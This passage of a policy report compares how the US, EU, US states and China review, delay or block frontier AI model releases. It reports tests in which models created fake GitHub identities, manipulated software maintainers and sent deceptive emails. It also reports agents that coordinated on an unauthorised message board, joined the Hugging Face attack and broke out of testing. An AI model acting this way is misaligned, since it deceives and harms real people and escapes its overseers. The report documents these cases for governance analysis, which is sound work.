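It is also unclear how far the review of GPT-5.6 reflects a lasting system. The partner clearances suggest a continuing practice, but nobody outside the process knows whether officials have asked for changes to later models or told a developer to wait. Thierer expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. The secrecy is good evidence that the process could be arbitrary. A 13-day delay is weaker evidence that it is burdensome, though losing internal use of a model for 30 days would be a much heavier burden.

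Conner worries most about favouritism, such as officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but denying it to the Democrats. Nothing public suggests that they have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they did, because the lists are secret and the criteria are unpublished. The government argues that the lists contain companies' confidential customer information. That is a fair reason to withhold names, but the government could still publish the criteria and the number of customers it rejected.

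Some smaller developers complained to Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, which would strengthen the largest companies. The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. There is no evidence yet that customers have switched for this reason. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced models to be exempt from review, but a developer that has not read the framework can't know whether its next model will be exempt.

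### The case for early review

Many of these critics want the government to test frontier models. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls for rigorous testing, although the organisation is suing over the procedure. Conner accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

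Reviewing a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it after launch, as the government did with Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service also expects early review to give agencies a better chance of finding ways to abuse a model before the public can use it.

Tests in July by AISI, the British government's testing body, support the case for skilled government testers. Nolan reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain software and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not necessarily see such behaviour. Officials would still want these findings before a launch, but AISI made them when customers already had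 access to both models.

Review before release can also come too late. At a security conference, OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. In its complaint, Protect Democracy cites an outside investigation that found about 1,200 agents coordinating on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI was already using the models internally, so a government review shortly before launch would have come after the harm began. Asking for near-final models makes the tests more realistic but delays them further.

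The Congressional Research Service also says that thirty days may be too short to find every serious risk, and that a government store of sensitive details about the best models would be an attractive target for hackers.

Secrecy about the benchmark is easier to defend than secrecy about the procedure. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a description of the hardest tasks might help attackers. Publishing which official makes the final decision, how long a review may last, or how a company can object creates neither risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to hide the framework "baffling" and wrote that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

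Even with a published framework, the most reckless developer could still decline a review. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. This would give the government more legal power to stop a release than Trump's order does, but officials would have to disclose their use of it and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override them. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge.

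## European and US state laws that can forbid a release

Executive Order 14409 gave US officials an early look at new models but no power to block their release. The European Union had already created such powers in its 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a general-purpose model off the market. In the United States, the California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that was too dangerous. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York removed the ban from its bill before it took effect.

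### Uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans selling or using AI systems in the EU for certain practices. These include building a face recognition database from photographs scraped off the internet, and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

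Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education. Microsoft and Google had already chosen to restrict emotion analysis, but employers could still buy it elsewhere. The ban covers, for example, software that listens to call centre staff and tells managers who sounds resentful. It applies even if the software is right 99% of the time, because it has no exception for accurate systems.

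The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give two reasons. The first is that the inferences are unreliable, which had also worried Google and Microsoft. The second is that employers have power over their staff, who can hardly refuse the monitoring. Accurate inferences would increase that power, because managers could detect resentment in their staff.

The ban allows medical and safety uses, and it applies only to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so software that analyses the wording of emails falls outside it. Tiredness does not count as an emotion, so a haulage firm may check its drivers for it. The call centre could use the same software on its customers, subject to other rules. The developer can therefore keep selling the capability, but not for the banned use.

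With a list of bans, companies know in advance what they can't sell, and no official has to weigh the benefits of each product. But legislators must either foresee a harmful practice or amend the law after it appears. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU's AI Act to ban systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had been making such images of real women in large numbers. The amendments also postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

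### Taking a model off the European market

A list of bans can't cover every use of a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra. For these models, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

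A full case would go through four steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information, a power set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk (one large enough to affect the EU as a whole), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
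4. Otherwise, the Commission can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office "may" hold the dialogue but doesn't have to. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the harsher measure has the looser condition, and a developer would surely argue in court that a withdrawal without an evaluation was disproportionate.

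A recital in the Act gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product checks (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial copy). Officials must state their reasons and normally give developers at least ten working days to reply, though they can act first in an emergency. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, took effect immediately and, according to the company, gave no specifics.

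The 2026 amendments did not change Article 93, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. No case of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is publicly known. Four months is a short time for such a case, and a developer could also have changed a model after private talks.

A developer does not need permission to launch a general-purpose AI model, so the model reaches Europeans unless the European Commission intervenes. Under Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, only the Commission enforces the rules on these models, so a national regulator with concerns about one has to ask the Commission to act.

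### The code of practice

Many developers have also promised to judge the risk themselves before a launch. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has itself determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It decides beforehand which levels of risk it would accept, tests the model, and leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards, or else restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It then sends the AI Office a report in which it justifies its decision and states whether outsiders influenced it. The AI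 Office can question the report, but the company does not need its approval to launch the model.

This is close to what OpenAI and Google already do under their own frameworks. The code is stricter in one way, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore assess cyberattacks even if its own policy, like Anthropic's, has no threshold for them.

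The word "acceptable" is the weak point because each company sets its own criteria for it. A company with a high tolerance for risk can honestly approve a model that a more cautious company would withhold. The AI Office could challenge the criteria and, in a serious case, use Article 93, but it would need experts who understood the model well enough to argue with the people who built it.

### The Irish regulator, Bard and Meta AI

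European privacy law delayed AI products before the AI Act existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful reason for using personal data and to assess serious privacy risks beforehand. Regulators can order a company to stop using the data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin, so they answer mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

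Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in the EU in mid-June 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, the document in which a company describes the privacy risks and how it will reduce them. The commission asked for both, and Google postponed the launch.

Google opened Bard to Europeans on 13 July, about a month late. By then it had explained more clearly how it used data and given users more control over that use. It also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. The DPC had objected because Google had not given it the means to check whether Bard would harm anyone, not because it had shown that Bard would.

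The dispute with Meta was about training data. Meta planned to start training its models on 26 June 2024 on public posts by adults in Europe who used Facebook and Instagram. Instead of asking for consent, it relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground the GDPR allows in some circumstances. People who disagreed had to fill in an objection form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and the DPC asked Meta to delay the training.

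Meta agreed on 14 June. It also delayed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, for a common position. In December the board concluded that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model, depending on the circumstances.

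Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025 with text features only and a model it had not trained on its European users' data. It began that training in May, after giving people longer notice, simplifying the objection form and adding measures to filter personal details out of the data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked Meta to delay only the training. Since Meta eventually launched the assistant without the data, much of the nine-month delay looks like Meta's own choice.

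The DPC got both delays by asking, but companies had reason to take such requests seriously. In spring 2023, Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. In August 2024, the DPC went to court to stop the social network X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

US officials had similar influence over OpenAI when they asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, but the DPC explained itself much better. It stated publicly what was missing and later what had changed, so outsiders could judge whether the delay had achieved anything. However, its power is limited to personal data, so it could not use the GDPR to stop a model that was dangerously good at hacking but handled everyone's data properly.

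### California and New York

California came close to a general ban on dangerous releases. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model publicly if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill applied the same limit to internal use, apart from training and testing.

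California's SB 1047 would have let each developer judge the risk of releasing a model, without needing an agency's approval. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that misjudged the risk or asked a court to stop the release. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

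Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model before or when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose as generating evidence for later policies, because legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting leaves society exposed.

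SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not itself forbid a dangerous release, but if the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain threshold, releasing one anyway breaks the law. The drawback is that a developer can avoid this risk by promising less in its framework.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban much like the one in SB 1047. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and rewrote most of the act to resemble SB 53.

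| Bill | Rule on dangerous releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Disclose the risks and follow the published framework | Newsom signed it in 2025 |
| RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Hochul required changes before she would sign |
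| RAISE Act in its final form | Disclose the risks and follow the published framework | Legislators adopted the agreed amendments in 2026 |

Illinois has since followed the disclosure approach too.

### Whether the law should require refusal

The best reason for a legal duty is that companies can abandon voluntary ones. Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards after a rival's release. Neither company could have exempted itself from SB 1047. A law also helps with the unilateralist's curse, because even the least worried developer has to obey it, at least if that developer sells where the law applies.

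Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that governments tend to regulate after disasters. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher doubt that a society could recover in the same way from an AI system smarter than humans that did not do what people wanted. They would require developers to prove that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

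*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which independent testers would examine each high-risk model and a regulator would use their results to decide whether to authorise its release. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year. That pace is out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart.

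Belfield also answers Newsom's complaint about size. A regulator would ideally select models by what they can do, but often nobody knows that until a model is trained or even released. The developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use. This is a good argument for using size to decide which models to examine, though it gives little reason to assume that smaller models are safe.

The harder problem is deciding what makes a risk unreasonable. Courts often apply that kind of standard in negligence cases, but usually after someone has been harmed. Before a release, a judge would have only tests and predictions. If SB 1047 had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the attorney general could have cited the model's attack on a web browser, and OpenAI would have cited the outside tests of its safeguards. A judge would have struggled to decide between them, and the attorney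 general might never have sued.

SB 1047 would still have changed OpenAI's incentives. Its leaders would have had to consider how a court would view their decision to release a model if the safeguards failed. A cautious lawyer might have advised a company to withhold useful models too, since the law would have penalised a harmful release but not an unnecessary refusal. Developers of downloadable models also worried because the bill covered modified versions that other people might make from their weights.

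Opponents also fear losing to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. But a ban on a few extremely dangerous releases is much narrower than a moratorium on developing AI.

### The federal bills

Two bills introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 would let federal officials shut down a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

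| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue an order | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| When | A catastrophic risk is present or impending | A serious incident has already happened |
| What the order can stop | Development, internal use or release | A model's operation or people's access to it |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | The bill sets no limit |
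| First appeal | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days | A petition, with a decision within five days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Only the FRONTIER Act could block a model before its release. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

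The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. Each 90-day renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

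Much of this would have improved the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government would have had to give Anthropic the evidence if the company asked for a hearing, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. It would also have needed a much stronger case, because the flaws Amazon reported were far less serious than 50 deaths.

The bill is weaker on judicial review. Except for constitutional claims, a judge could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer that used all ten days to request a hearing might wait 40 days for a decision. A provisional order as short as the one against Fable 5 could therefore still end before a court examined the evidence. The department would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

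Officials would have no other legal means of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls if they cited that risk as the reason. If they cited a lesser risk, such as access by foreign spies, they could argue that this limit on their powers did not apply.

The FRONTIER Act also limits the marginal-risk argument. It disregards dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is an AI model. A developer could therefore gain less by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers, as Anthropic did in June. The wording is open to dispute, because the definition of weapons help covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a rival's public model arguably makes such assistance available.

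The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed, independent organisation to assess their safety work. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The assessor could not stop a release itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a different proposal for a similar limit. That proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline.

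In exchange for these federal rules, the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. The list of overridden subjects does not mention a simple ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, so a state might still be able to pass something like SB 1047, though a developer would certainly challenge it.

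The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, but officials could order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing. The incident could be an unintended action that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, a model's attempt to resist being switched off, or a loss of control.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the order against Anthropic's models. This is plausible for the attack, although OpenAI could argue that the agents were undergoing a test when they broke out. It is doubtful for the order, since nobody reported that Fable 5 had caused damage or escaped control.

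Neither bill is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no AI safety bill had enough support. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were promoting another bill, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this informally and wanted "a little more process around it".

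Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were drafting another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027.

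Any of these bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want stricter rules but notes that Trump can veto such rules. Londono hopes the result will be lighter regulation that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

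### Legal limits on approval rules

A US law requiring approval before an AI model is released could fail in court, even if it is popular. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before it is published. Whether these protections apply to an AI model depends partly on whether releasing one counts as speech.

The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence. A federal court agreed with him that the program's source code was speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and the appeal ruling does not bind other courts.

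Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text a person uses the model to write, but not the model's weights, which are just numbers to a human reader. They still think an approval law could survive, because courts accept some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair. They are more pessimistic about a law that made AI research secret, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

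The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a fair procedure for censoring films requires the censors to decide quickly, prove that a film is unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a court. If releasing a model counts as speech, the wait of about 40 days that a developer could face under the FRONTIER Act might fail this test. A judge could still hear that objection, because the bill lets developers bring constitutional claims at any time.

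Under the major questions doctrine in US administrative law, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. A president would therefore struggle to turn a voluntary review, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, into a general licensing system without a new law.

Mark and Scher consider due process a smaller obstacle, but they advise regulators to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. A company that already holds an approval has more to lose than one that has only applied, and can expect a fuller hearing.

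They worry more about speed. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first rules, more than twice the time between OpenAI's two Astra models. The Act also lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, officials could not block one until Congress changed the law.

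## China's approval of AI services before public launch

Before a company in mainland China opens a chatbot to the public, it needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which can refuse it. In the European Union, a developer can launch a general-purpose AI model without a regulator's approval.

China's central government set out the rules in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, after publishing a draft in April, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still interim more than three years later. The national legislature included an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in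 China's AI Governance* found no official draft of the law.

Chinese officials call the procedure *bei'an*, which means putting something on file. In practice it works like a licence, because a company has to wait until the CAC accepts the filing, even though the name suggests that the company only has to notify the government.

### Which services need clearance

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A service must go through a security assessment and filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning it could influence what people think or get them to act together. Officials read this phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

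Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore build a model to summarise its own contracts without filing, and a laboratory could train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it in-house indefinitely.

The procedure depends on whose model a service uses. A company that offers its own model has to file it with the CAC. A company that builds a tutoring app on a model the CAC has already cleared only has to register the app with the CAC's local office.

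### From self-assessment to the public list

A company that files its own model goes through six steps:

1. It tests the model against a national standard, or hires an evaluator to do so, and writes a safety assessment report.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the report, the user agreement, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions and the rules its staff followed when they labelled training data.
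3. The provincial office checks the documents and questions the model itself.
4. If the office is satisfied, it sends the case to the national CAC, which consults other departments and can test the model again.
5. The CAC gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.
6. The company displays the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.

Officials can stop a service at the third or fourth step. After launch, the company has to repeat its own safety assessment whenever it makes an important change to the model.

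### The test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard for these assessments, in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports filing and registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
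| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The company writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out such content. At least 50 must address each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Evaluators then draw random samples:

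| Measure | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Required refusals | 300 questions | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Wrongful refusals | 300 questions | The model refuses at most 5% |

A model has to pass all three measures. Suppose a company tests a study assistant, and 942 of 1,000 answers pass human review while 951 pass a software check. The assistant refuses 294 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 27 of the 300 it should answer, mostly about modern history and ethnic customs. The limit is 15, so the assistant fails.

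The company retrains the assistant to be less cautious. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, or 4%, and required refusals fall to 287, or 95.7%, so it passes. If it had refused three fewer of the forbidden questions, it would have failed on that measure instead.

Because of the limit on wrongful refusals, a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics. The questions a general-purpose model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to say something about these subjects without harming the national image.

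The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before the company's filters remove anything, so it is less lenient than it looks, even though it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. A bigger weakness is that the pass marks are averages over all the risks. If 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass. Officials who question the model themselves would probably notice, but the published pass marks would not require them to reject it.

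The samples are also small enough for luck to affect the results. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of questions in the long run has roughly a 15% chance of exceeding the limit in a sample of 300.

Companies also write their own questions, which lets them choose easy ones. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A company that reuses the same questions may only be teaching the model to answer those questions. The standard partly guards against this by requiring new questions at least once a month.

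### Political content and public safety

An answer that promotes terrorism and one that harms the national image count equally against a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then makes a single decision about the whole service, so if it refuses approval, the public can't tell whether it considered the chatbot dangerous to people or embarrassing to the government.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, describes information control as a central goal of China's rules on algorithms and AI, though the rules also cover much else. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2024) traces two earlier regulations, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, to the Communist Party's long-standing concerns about online content, and found that academics, journalists, technologists and company researchers also helped to shape them. The organisations that drafted the standard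 likewise include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security as well as Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei.

Many of the 31 risks, such as medical chatbots that give grossly inaccurate advice or recruitment tools that discriminate by age, would worry regulators anywhere. The political requirements are harder to defend as safety measures because they protect the government from criticism, and a user who wants sound medical advice can't choose a service without those requirements.

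### Whether the test covers severe misuse

None of the 31 risks is about cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the main dangers covered by American companies' safety frameworks. A model that explained how to build a bomb would probably break the rule against other illegal content. But a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to do it, and the test does not measure ability, so an agent that could break into a power company's network might get a perfect score.

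Chinese officials know about these dangers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the February 2024 forerunner of the standard, told companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It also urged caution about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no pass mark for any of these risks.

The CAC may test for such risks privately. If it does not, a model as good at hacking as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could get clearance without anyone asking about that skill. The CAC had been clearing services for three years when Z.ai delayed the release of that model's weights, apparently the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. The approval system does not seem to have led companies to make such decisions in public.

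### Approvals, delays and rejections

The first approvals became public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the companies that opened chatbots to the public that day. Baidu had offered its chatbot, Ernie Bot, only to selected users since March.

Approvals are now routine. China had cleared 988 generative AI services by the end of June 2026, according to the financial news outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on the subject, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator therefore cleared about two services a day over those four months. Local offices had also registered 955 apps that used cleared models.

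The CAC's notice contains no figures for applications, rejections or waiting times, so the approval rate is unclear. It would be 96% if 1,300 services had applied, but only 50% if 2,500 had. Companies also have little reason to announce failed applications.

Most information about delays comes from the press. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that the CAC had stalled an application by Apple and Alibaba to bring AI features to Chinese iPhones, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials delayed approval for a reason unrelated to the test.

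### Benefits and costs

Chinese regulators say the filing system is meant to promote innovation as well as regulate it, and the number of approvals partly supports them. The system clears two services a day and has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products. Its standard is published, which is an advantage over the secret US framework for reviewing models before release, because a start-up can find out what officials expect before it applies. Companies must also do the required work before launch, so officials can demand changes before anyone depends on the service.

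Critics object mainly to the censorship, which affects everyone who uses an approved chatbot. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The standard also requires companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information", so people have reason to be careful about what they ask.

The financial cost is probably hardest on small developers. A company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week, and staff to monitor the service. A few months' delay is also serious when rivals release new models so often. But a small company can avoid much of the cost and delay by building on a model that the CAC has already cleared, which may be why registrations are growing quickly.

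Some of the benefits may not occur in practice. In its introduction to the English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### Export controls

The filing system covers release within mainland China. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed a second power, which would cover release abroad. Their draft would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

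The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, and the draft export catalogue covers hacking, which the domestic test leaves out. It would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that helps find software flaws, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the ministry's spokesperson. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exporting agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and models trained on the most sensitive national data. Models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

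For a restricted model, the procedure would depend on how the company offers it abroad:

| Form of release abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | No export licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud overseas | Automatic licence possible |
| New open-source publication | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |

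The Chinese draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also expressly does not restrict remote access by foreigners, which the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated as an export. In July, officials had discussed a stricter approach with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that would have restricted overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report.

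The ministry wants to encourage open-source development, which has helped Chinese models gain users around the world. But the arrangement is an odd way to protect against misuse, because a company would need an ordinary licence to install a very large model at one bank in Frankfurt but would get an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone, including the bank, even though nobody can recall published weights.

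China also restricts technology for reasons other than misuse. Chinese analysts told Global Times, a state newspaper, that controls on technology exports were necessary to protect national security and keep core technologies from going abroad. They argued that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

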